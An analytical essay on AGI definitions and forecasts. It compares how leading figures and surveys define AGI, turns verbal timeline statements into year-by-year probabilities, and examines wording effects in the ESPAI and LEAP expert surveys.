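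*A Definition of AGI*, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in October 2025, defines AGI as matching the abilities of a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten domains worth 10% each, following a leading psychological theory of human cognition, and adapts psychologists' tests of people. Sarma and colleagues report scores of 27% for GPT-4 and 57% for GPT-5, with severe weaknesses in long-term memory. A high total can be misleading, because an AI with no long-term memory and perfect scores in the other nine domains would get 90% but forget every conversation with its user.

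Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, uses "minimal AGI" to mean an AI that can do the mental tasks people can typically do. Hassabis's standard, which involves a discovery like relativity, is higher, so Legg's event should come first. The two could therefore give different years even if they agree completely about how AI will progress.

Top-human-expert-dominating AI, or TED-AI, matches or beats the best human professionals at virtually all mental tasks, including learning new skills. The term comes from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. Kokotajlo's forecast with a median of 2030 is for the arrival of TED-AI.

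The main AGI question on Metaculus has four conditions. One AI system must pass as human in a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it, answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems, and assemble a complicated model car with a robot. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. The robot task makes it too strict for anyone who cares about office work or research. But none of the conditions requires long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could meet all four and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

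| Definition | Tasks | Compared with | Physical work | Cost and speed | Working alone | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's powerful AI | Most relevant fields, and all kinds of remote work | Nobel laureates and the most capable people | Only through a computer | Millions of copies at 10–100 times human speed | Hours to weeks | Nobody named |
| Hassabis's human-level AI | All mental abilities | The best that human minds have done | In some statements | No requirement | Long-term planning, no set length | Expert opinion and exhaustive tests |
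| OpenAI Charter | Most economically valuable work | Humans, unspecified | Unclear | No requirement | "Highly autonomous", no set length | Nobody named |
| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Most mental tasks | Median skilled adult | No | No requirement | Separate scale | Nobody named |
| *A Definition of AGI* | Ten mental domains | Well-educated adult | No | Mental speed is one domain | No requirement | Test scores |
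| Legg's minimal AGI | Everyday range of mental tasks | Typical person | No | No requirement | No set length | Nobody named |
| TED-AI | Virtually all mental tasks | Best professionals | No | Assumes adequate resources | Enough for remote jobs | Nobody named |
| Metaculus question | Four set tests | Varies by test | Yes, a robot | No requirement | No long tasks | Metaculus, by written rules |

The last column shows a trade-off between how easily a definition can be checked and how closely it matches what people want to know. An outsider could check the Metaculus conditions or the Hendrycks scores without asking anyone's opinion, but those tests omit much of what people care about, such as whether an AI can run a project for a month. The definitions that match most closely have nobody assigned to decide whether they have been met.

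### From the laboratory to the economy

All eight definitions describe what an AI can do. Other forecasts are about what the world does with it. Sarma and colleagues divide the process into three stages:

1. The capability exists. An AI system has the ability for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
2. People deploy it. Companies have built the ability into widely used products or ways of working, but there are no broad social effects yet.
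3. Society starts to transform. AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or relations between countries on a large scale.

Productivity across American manufacturing did not rise until two to four decades after factories first adopted electric power. If a laboratory builds human-level AI in 2030 and the economy takes just as long to respond, the large economic effects would appear between 2050 and 2070. A computer scientist who predicted human-level AI in 2030 and an economist who predicted those effects around 2060 could then both be right.

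The delay could be much shorter for AI. Factories had to replace machinery to use electricity, while a company can send new software to its customers overnight. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. A capable enough AI might also help businesses install it. If the delay were five years, the economist should have predicted 2035, and predicting 2060 would have been a mistake about how fast businesses change. So the three stages can reconcile two forecasts only if the delay between stages is believable.

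"Transformative AI" belongs to the third stage. Holden Karnofsky, a philanthropist and AI researcher, defined it in 2016 as AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Forecasters often take this to mean a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. A gap between Hassabis's date and a date for transformative AI isn't a disagreement, because the two dates are for different events.

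The first stage is also the hardest for outsiders to see. A company may keep a system private for months, and Sarma and colleagues doubt that laboratory tests can always establish the broad abilities that matter most. People acting on a forecast should choose the stage that affects them. A dangerous ability can matter before anyone sells a system that has it, while a government planning to retrain workers can wait for signs in the job market. In RAND's 2024 policy exercises, participants' recommendations changed dramatically depending on how they defined AGI and how much time they thought they had.

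### Three hard cases

Applying a definition to imaginary systems, such as the three below, is a good way to test whether you have understood it. The first proves great theorems and does expert work in other subjects, but fails visual puzzles that a child could solve. The second does all of a scientist's thinking but has no hands, so it can design experiments but not carry them out. The third matches every human expert at mental work but costs ten times as much.

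| Definition | Great theorems, fails easy visual puzzles | Designs experiments, cannot run them | Matches every expert at ten times the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's powerful AI | No, read strictly | Yes, if it can direct people and machines | No |
| Hassabis's human-level AI | No | Yes, unless robots count | Probably, unless robots count |
| OpenAI Charter | Probably | Depends how much valuable work is manual | Unclear |
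| DeepMind's Competent AGI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *A Definition of AGI* | No, but a high score | Yes | Yes |
| Legg's minimal AGI | No | Yes | Yes |
| TED-AI | No | Yes | Yes |
| Metaculus question | No | No | Only if it can also work a robot |

The theorem-prover is the kind of jagged system that Hassabis rules out. Its theorems wouldn't satisfy him either, because he thinks coming up with a conjecture as good as the Riemann hypothesis is much harder than solving a difficult problem. The system comes closer to meeting Amodei's definition, since he gives proving unsolved theorems as an example of intelligence and requires superiority in only "most" fields. But he also requires world-beating skill with video and a computer screen, which an AI that can't solve a child's picture puzzle lacks. The system does meet DeepMind's definition of Competent AGI, which allows for gaps.

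An AI can meet Amodei's definition of powerful AI without a physical body. He compares powerful AI in biology to a senior researcher who tells graduate students which experiments to run. The AI would fail his definition only if it couldn't give those instructions or operate lab equipment through a computer. The same AI would fail the Metaculus criteria because it couldn't build the model car, even if it helped cure many diseases.

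Cost matters most in the third case. Suppose an expert costs $100 an hour and the AI costs $1,000. Amodei sets no price, but his "country of geniuses" requires millions of copies. Even one million would cost $1 billion an hour, or almost $9 trillion a year, which nobody could afford. The system would meet definitions based on ability alone as soon as it worked. Price also doesn't matter for TED-AI, because Sarma and colleagues' description assumes adequate resources. The Charter is hard to apply, because "outperform" could mean doing better work or doing it at a price that an employer would pay. One of the main questions in the large surveys of AI researchers requires machines to be cheaper than workers, so this AI would not count until its price fell by more than 90%.

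### How much of the disagreement is about definitions

There is a good case that differing definitions explain most of the disagreement between forecasts. In one large survey, AI researchers gave median dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of machines taking over human work. Few disputes between rival camps of experts involve a gap that big. The eight definitions above range from matching a typical person's abilities to matching the best that humanity has ever done, and people can call any of them AGI. Sarma and colleagues accept that definitions account for much of the apparent disagreement.

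But they also find that substantial disagreement remains when definitions and information are the same. People with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions. Their clearest example is a 2025 survey question about whether AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematical problems, each with a million-dollar prize, and a solution to one is much easier to verify than the arrival of AGI. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%. Everyone was forecasting the same event, so the gap of 51 percentage points came from different beliefs about AI.

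Asking each forecaster about the other's event shows how much of the gap between their forecasts comes from different definitions and how much comes from a difference of opinion. Suppose Ann expects Nobel-level AI in 2028 and Ben expects human-level AI in 2031. If Ann expects human-level AI in 2030, then two of the three years between their forecasts come from the definitions and one comes from a difference of opinion.

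At Davos, Amodei came close to forecasting Hassabis's event. He expected AI that is "better than humans at everything" in one to two years, or maybe a little longer. Such an AI would have all the cognitive capabilities of humans and could also control a robot, so this event is at least as hard as the one Hassabis expected in five to ten years. Neither man attached a probability to his range, and Amodei may have been using "everything" loosely. Even so, this is strong evidence that they disagreed about more than definitions. In Gee's transcript, Amodei says the difference in their timelines "ultimately comes down to how fast you close the loop", meaning how soon AI can take over the work of building better AI.

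## Turn the statements into probabilities by year

At Davos, neither Amodei nor Hassabis gave probabilities by year. An analyst comparing their forecasts has to estimate those probabilities from a sentence or two, and most of the numbers will be the analyst's own. It helps to mark those numbers as assumptions and then change them one at a time to see which ones matter.

### From one probability to a curve

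Hassabis's forecast is easier to convert because he accepted a figure of 50% by the end of the decade at Davos. Getting a probability for the end of 2027 from that figure requires an assumption about how the probability rises from year to year.

The simplest assumption is a constant hazard rate. The hazard rate, written λ, is the chance per year that the event happens, given that it has not happened yet. If λ never changes, the probability that the event happens within t years is

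P(by t) = 1 − exp(−λt)

The term exp(−λt) is the probability that the event still hasn't happened after t years. It shrinks by the same proportion every year.

Counting from January 2026, the end of 2030 is five years away, so even odds by then mean 1 − exp(−5λ) = 0.5. That gives λ = ln 2 / 5, or about 0.139 a year. The end of 2027 is two years away, so the probability by then is 1 − exp(−0.139 × 2), or about 24%.

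Hassabis gave only the 50%. The analyst assumed that the decade ends in December 2030 and that the hazard is constant. The constant hazard matters much more than the end date, which makes a modest difference. If the decade ended in December 2029, the probability would be 29% instead of 24%.

A constant hazard suits an event that is equally likely to happen in any year, such as a lucky discovery. The hazard for human-level AI could rise instead, because developers have more computing power each year and AI may be speeding up their research. In the table, the probability by 2030 stays at 50% and only the shape of the hazard changes.

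| By the end of | Constant hazard | Hazard rises in a straight line from zero | Hazard doubles every year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 13% | 3% | 2% |
| 2027 | 24% | 10% | 6% |
| 2028 | 34% | 22% | 14% |
| 2029 | 43% | 36% | 28% |
| 2030 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2035 | 75% | 94% | Over 99% |

The hazard could also fall if growth in computing power becomes too expensive and has to slow down. A hazard that halves every year gives a 42% chance by the end of 2027 but only a 51% chance of it ever happening. So Hassabis's remark is compatible with any probability from 6% to 42% by the end of 2027.

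His other remarks narrow this down a little. Business Chief's *AGI Could Be Ready by 2030, Says Google DeepMind CEO* quotes him at Stanford expecting AGI in "maybe like 2030 plus or minus a year". Suppose he said this in mid-2026 and his median was mid-2030. Only 26% of his probability would fall in the years 2029 to 2031 under a constant hazard, compared with 49% under a straight-line rise and 68% under a doubling hazard. People who say "plus or minus a year" usually mean that the event will probably happen within that range, and only the doubling hazard clearly fits that meaning.

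However, a doubling hazard is a poor fit for the "five to 10 years" he mentioned at Davos, because it implies a 94% probability by the end of 2032. The 24% figure simplifies the arithmetic below, but it is probably higher than he believed in January.

### From words to numbers

Amodei gave no probability at Davos, so his words need converting into one first. Several organisations have official scales for this. *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the office that oversees the American intelligence agencies (ODNI), defines "likely" as 55–80%, "very likely" as 80–95% and "almost certain" as 95–99%. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, lists other scales on which "likely" starts higher, including 60–90% for NATO, 66–90% for the European Food Safety Authority and 66–100% for the UN's climate panel.

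People who haven't been given an official scale may not use probability words the way it defines them. In *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019), 924 people read sentences from American intelligence reports and put numbers on the probability words. "Likely" averaged 73%, well inside the official range, but individuals varied widely. When readers saw only the words, the ranges they gave overlapped the official ones by 32% on average. Printing the official numbers in brackets after each word raised the overlap to 66%.

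Experts also differ in what they mean by "likely". According to *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional avalanche forecasters took it to mean 50% or less. One explanation is that even a 10% chance of setting off an avalanche seems high to someone deciding whether to cross a slope. A person who thinks human-level AI would be dangerous might use "likely" in the same way.

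Some words, such as "possibly", shouldn't be converted at all. Anthropic's February 2025 statement said "possibly by 2026 or 2027". Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, use a human average of about 37% for "possible", drawn from 20 earlier studies. But people in those studies split into one group that meant almost 0% and another that meant almost 50%, so few of them meant 37%. The paper also tested 19 language models, which averaged about 51%. Anyone who asks a chatbot to convert Anthropic's statement will probably get a higher number than most people would give.

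Amodei's 2024 essay uses "could", which is no easier to turn into a probability. Teigen notes that the IPCC's reports use "could" repeatedly even though it isn't on the panel's scale of likelihood terms.

Negative phrases need extra care. At Davos, Amodei said it was "very hard" to see how his forecast could take longer than a few years, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. If that means "very unlikely to take longer", the American scale gives 5–20% for a late arrival, and therefore 80–95% for an arrival within a few years. This subtraction may be inaccurate, because Petridis and colleagues report that people's average numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" add up to 85 rather than 100. Readers' estimates in the study by Wintle and colleagues also varied more for negative words, with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points for "unlikely" and 13 for "likely".

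A reporter's rewording can also change the probability. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) describes the "decent chance" in Amodei's January essay as his "strong belief". If "decent chance" means 50% and "strong belief" means 85%, the rewording adds 35 percentage points.

An analyst might read Amodei's "2026 or 2027" as a 60%, 80% or 90% probability by the end of 2027, though each figure is an assumption. On the American scale, 60% is near the bottom of "likely", 80% is the boundary between "likely" and "very likely", and 90% is well inside "very likely".

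In February 2026, a few weeks after Davos, Amodei gave odds that can be used to check the three assumed readings. He was speaking to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He put the chance of a "country of geniuses" within ten years at 90%, and later in the same conversation at 95% or 99%. For one to two years, which he widened to "maybe more like one to three", he called it "more like a 50/50 thing". The table compares his odds with the three readings, using a constant hazard and counting from January 2026 throughout.

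| Reading of Amodei | By end of 2026 | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed: 60% by end of 2027 | 37% | 60% | 90% | 99% |
| Assumed: 80% by end of 2027 | 55% | 80% | 98% | Over 99% |
| Assumed: 90% by end of 2027 | 68% | 90% | Over 99% | Over 99% |
| His odds: 50% within two years | 29% | 50% | 82% | 97% |
| His odds: 50% within three years | 21% | 37% | 69% | 90% |

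Even the lowest assumed reading is higher than what he told Patel. The 90% reading also implies a 68% chance by the end of 2026, which he never claimed.

The last two rows closely match Amodei's ten-year figures. With a constant hazard, even odds within three years imply 90% within ten, and even odds within two years imply 97%. The match may be partly luck, since he gave his figures in conversation and probably didn't calculate them. Still, a constant hazard describes his statements fairly well, while Hassabis's "plus or minus a year" suggests a steep rise. Amodei also told Patel why he stopped at 90%. He reserved about 5% for disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroyed the chip factories, and another 5% for the possibility that AI won't master work that is hard to check, such as writing a novel or making a fundamental scientific discovery.

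If an analyst reads Amodei's forecast as an 80% chance by the end of 2027, it is 56 percentage points above Hassabis's 24%. With Amodei's own odds, the gap is 13 to 26 points, so most of the 56-point gap comes from the analyst's reading.

A Chinese news report in April said that Hassabis had called human-level AI "very likely" within five years. Across the medical studies in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, "very likely" meant 84% on average. Assuming a constant hazard, 84% by spring 2031 implies about 46% by the end of 2027, nearly twice the January figure, but this estimate depends heavily on the translation of one adverb. His October range of "two to three years" gives 28% by the end of 2027 if he meant a 50% chance within two and a half years.

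### When one event includes another

These percentages are still for different events, but if the harder one can't happen until the easier one has, the harder one can't be more probable by any date.

Leave aside Amodei's requirements about speed and millions of copies, and consider ability alone. Hassabis wants an AI that can do everything the best human minds have done, which would include matching Nobel laureates across many fields. If so, human-level AI includes Nobel-level ability, and

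P(human-level AI by t) ≤ P(Nobel-level ability by t)

for every date t. Hassabis's 50% by the end of 2030 therefore puts a floor under his probability for something like Amodei's event but no ceiling over it. He could give Nobel-level ability 95% by then, and on the evidence of Davos alone he might agree with Amodei about 2027.

Forecasters can easily break this rule when the questions about the two events come months apart. Teigen notes that people's intuitive probabilities are often inconsistent with it.

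One person can consistently hold a confident version of Amodei's forecast together with Hassabis's. Suppose she gives Nobel-level AI an 80% chance by the end of 2027. To get from there to human-level AI by the end of 2030, she needs two conditional probabilities, meaning probabilities that apply only if something else has happened:

- If Nobel-level AI has arrived by the end of 2027, she gives human-level AI a 55% chance by the end of 2030.
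- If it hasn't, she gives human-level AI a 30% chance by the end of 2030.

Her overall probability of human-level AI by 2030 is 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.44 + 0.06 = 0.50. She can therefore say that Nobel-level AI will probably arrive by 2027 and that human-level AI has even odds of arriving by 2030 without contradicting herself.

The analyst chose all three inputs to make the total 50%, so they show that the two forecasts are compatible but not that the combination is plausible. The most questionable input is the 55%, which implies a 45% chance that AI would still lack some human abilities after millions of Nobel-level AIs had been available for three years. Somebody who expects AI to speed up AI research would replace the 55% with a much higher number. At 90%, the total becomes 0.72 + 0.06, or 78%.

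Hassabis said at Davos that there might be "one or two missing ingredients". If nobody knows what they are, more researchers might not find them quickly, which is an argument for a number like 55%. Whether the two forecasts are consistent therefore depends on how much Nobel-level AI would shorten the remaining work.

### What a missed date teaches

Now suppose both forecasts were about the same event, with written resolution criteria. One forecaster gave it an 80% chance of happening by the end of 2027, and the other gave it 24%. You thought each forecaster was equally likely to have the right probabilities. The end of 2027 comes and the event hasn't happened.

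To update your trust, multiply your trust in each forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave to what happened, then rescale the results so that they add up to 100%. The first forecaster gave a 20% chance to no event by the end of 2027, and the second gave it 76%. So your trust in the first becomes

0.5 × 0.20 / (0.5 × 0.20 + 0.5 × 0.76) = 0.10 / 0.48 ≈ 21%

and your trust in the second becomes 79%. This is a big change, but it doesn't refute the first forecaster, who always allowed a one-in-five chance of this outcome. If the event had happened on time, your trust would have moved the other way, to 77% and 23%.

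How much a missed forecast lowers your trust in a forecaster depends on the probability you assign to his words. If Amodei's words meant 90%, a miss lowers your trust in him to 12%, but if they meant 50%, your trust falls only to 40%. An analyst who assigns too high a probability in 2026 will therefore judge him too harshly if he has missed by 2028.

How much you should trust each forecaster also depends on when the event finally happens. Suppose it happens during 2028, and both forecasters had constant hazards. The first gave that year an 11% chance, because most of her probability came earlier, and the second gave it 10%. Over the whole history, your trust ends up at 53% for the first and 47% for the second, almost where it started. Missing the deadline looks terrible at the time, but it has very little effect on your final trust if the event happens a few months later.

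Forecasters should also lower their own probabilities as years pass without the event. Someone who gave 50% by the end of 2030 might now have three years left instead of five. If her hazard was constant, she should now give only 34%. If it was rising in a straight line, she should give 44%. If it was doubling every year, she should give 47%, because she had expected very little to happen in the first two years. A forecaster who still gives 50% by 2030 at the end of 2027 must have seen some encouraging progress.

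Such progress is also evidence. Hassabis moved his dates closer between January and October 2026, even though, by his own account, the event he was forecasting had not happened. Those months passing without the event would, on their own, have lowered his probability for 2030, so he must have given more weight to what AI learned to do in that time.

The usual way to score a probability is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. It is (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

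| Probability given for the end of 2027 | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 80% | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 24% | 0.58 | 0.06 |
| 6% | 0.88 | Under 0.01 |

Squaring the error penalizes confident mistakes heavily and gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes the chance is 60%, her expected score is lowest when she says 60%, so she can't gain by exaggerating or hedging.

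A single score is weak evidence of skill, because about one in five of the events to which a good forecaster gives an 80% chance won't happen. Scores on many questions are better evidence. Giving a probability for each year also produces several scores instead of one, but they aren't independent, since an event that hasn't happened by 2028 hadn't happened by 2027 either.

### Combining the forecasts

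A reader who has to act may want a single number. The simplest method is a weighted average of the probabilities for the same event by the same date. With a weight w on the 80% forecaster, the combined probability is

w × 0.80 + (1 − w) × 0.24

which is 38% when w is a quarter, 52% when w is a half and 66% when w is three quarters. Average the probabilities and not the headline years, since one is a deadline and the other a median.

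Averaging the forecasters' full probability curves lets you update the combined forecast when a predicted date passes without the event. With equal starting weights and constant hazards, the combined probability of the event by the end of 2030 is 74% as of January 2026. If the event hasn't happened by the end of 2027, that probability drops to 46%, partly because less time remains and partly because the slower forecaster now gets more weight.

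Agreement between forecasters is extra evidence only to the extent that they drew on different information. Suppose you start at even odds and two people each tell you 80%. If they worked from completely separate evidence, you could multiply their odds of 4 to 1 and get 16 to 1, or 94%. If they both looked at the same chart, your estimate would stay at 80%.

The same thing happens in larger groups. If n forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, their average is only as accurate as that of n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent forecasters. With a correlation of 0.8, ten forecasters are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and a hundred to about 1.25. Heads of AI companies read the same research, watch the same scaling trends and hear one another's predictions, so their errors are probably strongly correlated. Each also sees private results from his own laboratory,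 so Amodei and Hassabis together count as more than one independent forecaster but fewer than two.

Relative dates can also make two forecasts seem to agree. Kanchwala notes that Amodei and Hassabis have both projected a date two to three years away, but Amodei did so in January 2025 and Hassabis in October 2026.

The weight w is a judgment about each forecaster's track record, information and incentives, so reasonable people will choose different values. Often they won't need to agree. If a government would start preparing at a 20% chance, it should prepare whatever the weights, because both forecasts are above 20%. If it would act only at 50%, the decision depends on whether w is above or below about 0.46, and on whether 80% is the right reading of "2026 or 2027".

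## Set them beside surveys and panels, and read the question wording

The typical AI researcher surveyed and the typical superforecaster both expect human-level AI much later than Amodei or Hassabis does. But each group answered a different question, and seemingly trivial changes in wording have coincided with differences of decades in the median forecast.

### The survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace's research project AI Impacts ran the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 edition, the largest. The researchers wrote to about 20,000 people who had published the year before at any of five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal, and 2,778 responded.

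The main question was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage, such as serving on a jury. They also had to judge when HLMI would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. In aggregate, the 1,714 people who got this question gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and 50% by 2047.

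In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi calls this a very high bar because "every task" includes physical work. An AI that outdid every Nobel laureate but couldn't rewire a house would not count. Machines that beat people at every task would presumably do Nobel-level research too, so the 10% by 2027 is the minimum probability these researchers should give to Nobel-level ability by Amodei's date. No one asked them for that probability, and they might have put it far above 10%.

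Each respondent gave three points on a cumulative curve, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve from the gamma family to each person's points and then averaged all the curves. (The constant-hazard curve used earlier is the simplest member of that family.) Adamczewski (2024) points out in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps involve judgment calls. Averaging also hides disagreement among respondents. If one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the other nine thought it impossible by then, the average would be 10%, the same as if all ten had said 10%.

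The survey's median barely moved between the 2016 edition (2061) and the 2022 edition (2060), so the wait got shorter. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that it fell from 45 years to 37. In 2023, after the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the median dropped to 2047, a wait of 24 years. The title of AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which covers the 2024 edition, ends with "sooner than we thought", which suggests that the dates moved earlier again. The title doesn't give the size of the change, so the calculations below use the 2023 dates.

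### Tasks or occupations

Grace and colleagues also asked 774 respondents about the full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which every occupation has become automatable. An occupation counted as automatable once unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than human workers. The instructions about juries and feasibility were the same as for HLMI. The aggregate forecast for FAOL was a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116, 69 years after the HLMI median.

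These dates are in the wrong order. Occupations consist of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply, they can also do every occupation, and FAOL should come no later than HLMI. Chance differences between the people who got each question are unlikely to explain the gap, because the organisers assigned questions at random and found a gap of more than sixty years in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

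Grace and colleagues don't know the cause but suggest several possibilities. One is that only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", so respondents had to allow for wars and other disasters when answering about FAOL.

A straight line between the two FAOL dates gives about 15% by 2047, when HLMI has reached 50%. If a major disruption would rule out automation by 2047 altogether, respondents would need to have seen a 70% chance of one for the condition to explain the whole gap. Few of them can have been that pessimistic, so the condition probably explains only a small part of it.

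The questions respondents answered just beforehand may matter more. The FAOL group first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Their most common answers fell under computing and mathematics, the category that includes their own job. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date than someone thinking about "every task" in the abstract. Some respondents may also have thought of physical work only when they read the word "occupations", or answered about adoption despite the instruction.

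It isn't clear which date is the better guide to what researchers believe. Thinking through specific cases is usually good practice in forecasting, which favours 2116. Other answers suggest that respondents to the HLMI question didn't think through many specific cases. The survey's aggregate forecast put AI proving theorems good enough for top mathematics journals 22 years away (AI was doing this by 2026) and HLMI 24 years away, which leaves only two years between that one task and all tasks.

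### Years first or probabilities first

Half of the respondents answered a fixed-probabilities version of every question about dates. They wrote down how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI. The other half answered a fixed-years version, in which they gave the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. (Most other questions used 50 years. The 40 began as a mistake in an earlier edition, and the organisers kept it so that results would stay comparable.)

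People answering either version give three points on the same curve, so a consistent person would produce the same curve both times. But the 50% point was 17 years away (2040) for the first group and 34 years away (2057) for the second. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate. They gave the two equal weight, which produced the well-known 2047 figure.

People may take hints from the numbers in a question. Someone shown 10, 20 and 40 years may feel that a sensible answer spreads probability across all three, while someone who has to supply the years gets no such hint.

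Interviewers usually ask the heads of AI companies "when?" and get a year in reply. That is closer to the fixed-probabilities version of the survey question, so the fairer date to compare with Hassabis's 2030 is probably 2040. Matching the question wording in this way narrows the gap between him and the researchers from 17 years to ten.

### The expert panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same panel new questions every month. Its first full report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), covers 339 experts from industry, academia and policy. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions.

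In the panel's eighth wave, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the term meant a commercially available AI system that meets two conditions:

- In every mainly non-physical occupation, it can outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, judged by how people performed in 2025.
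- It costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

This standard is lower than HLMI in some ways, since it excludes physical work and allows the AI to cost more than a person. An AI that matched every expert but cost ten times as much would still fail. An AI that excelled at law, medicine and physics but was a mediocre translator would also fail, because the definition covers every non-physical occupation.

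A footnote to the same article instead describes the event as the first year in which a commercial system beats "the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks". Beating the best person alive is harder than beating someone at the 90th percentile, but "the vast majority" of tasks could leave out whole occupations, so meeting one definition doesn't guarantee meeting the other. Anyone who quotes the panel's dates should also quote the definition in the main text.

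The institute asked panelists for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP panelists would agree that AGI exists, rather than asking when AGI would exist. It also asked which year this agreement would come, if it did. The median expert gave an 80% probability of agreement and, if it came, a 25% chance that it would come by 2039, 50% by 2050, and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

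### Take the "if" out of the LEAP median

A headline such as "experts expect AGI by 2050" leaves out the "if". The 2050 median applies only to the 80% of futures in which most panelists agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. To include the other 20%, multiply every conditional probability by 0.8:

P(agreement by t) = 0.8 × P(agreement by t, given agreement before 2100)

| By | If agreement comes before 2100 | Overall |
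|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The overall probability reaches 50% when the conditional probability reaches 0.5 / 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between 50% and 75%, so by linear interpolation the experts' unconditional median is halfway between 2050 and 2065, in 2057 or 2058. If the superforecasters' curve has the same shape, their median moves from 2047 to 2054 or 2055.

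This is only an approximation, because the 80% and the years are separate medians across the panel. The panelist who gave the median answer to one question may not have given the median answer to the other.

LEAP's 2050 and ESPAI's 2047 look almost the same, but the ESPAI figure already includes people who think HLMI will never happen, because Grace and colleagues entered "never" as 100 million years. Without the "if" in LEAP's forecast, the two medians are about ten years apart. Even this comparison isn't quite fair, because the ESPAI date still assumes that science continues without disruption.

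People may also not agree that a system is AGI until some time after it exists. Observers disagreed about GPT-6 Astra, and LEAP's panelists might argue for years about a system that met their definition. If they took three years to agree, the panel's date for AGI itself would be 2054 or 2055.

Another result from the same wave suggests that the definition makes the forecast date later. Panelists rated how important AI would be in 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. On average, experts gave a 35% chance that it would rank with agriculture or higher, but the table implies only about a 22% chance of agreed AGI by then. Perhaps many experts expect AI to change the world as much as agriculture did without meeting the AGI definition, or perhaps they never compared their two answers. Some of the difference may also come from comparing an average with a median.

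### Criticisms and replies

Only 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts reached in 2023 took part, and the rest may think differently. In a comment under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly argued that researchers who don't worry about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts replies in its *FAQ* that the invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people couldn't have known the survey would ask about risk. The organisers also paid respondents, and 95% of those who answered at least one question finished the survey. A similar survey by another team, published in 2025, had a response rate of 4%.

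That argument is mainly about risk. For dates, the one substantial bias that AI Impacts reports is in the opposite direction. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than everyone else, and they were only 84% as likely to respond as the average person invited. Even if they made up half of the people invited, correcting for this would make the date only about a year earlier. Nonresponse could explain a gap of decades only if the people who didn't respond differed in some way that the organisers didn't measure.

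A more serious objection is that people who know how to build AI may not know how to forecast it. Grace and colleagues largely accept this, and count the wording effects as evidence against the accuracy of their own results, because a group with a firm view would not double its estimate of the wait when the question was framed differently. They still think AI researchers are among the people best placed to guess.

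LEAP partly tests this objection, because its superforecasters have good forecasting records and most of its experts don't. The two groups' conditional medians were only three years apart, so a lack of forecasting skill probably doesn't explain the experts' late dates. But the groups read much of the same public evidence, so they could share a mistake.

An earlier LEAP wave also had a wording problem. The institute described three scenarios for AI in 2030, from slow to rapid progress, and based a question on which one reality would most resemble. Panelists who expected less progress than the slow scenario, or a mixture of all three, had no way to say so.

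The institute then misreported the result as a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. Panelists had instead estimated what share of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030. An expert who is sure that 2030 will be hard to classify and that 23% of panelists will choose "rapid" would answer 23%. So would an expert who sees a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will. But the first expert sees no chance that most of the panel will choose it.

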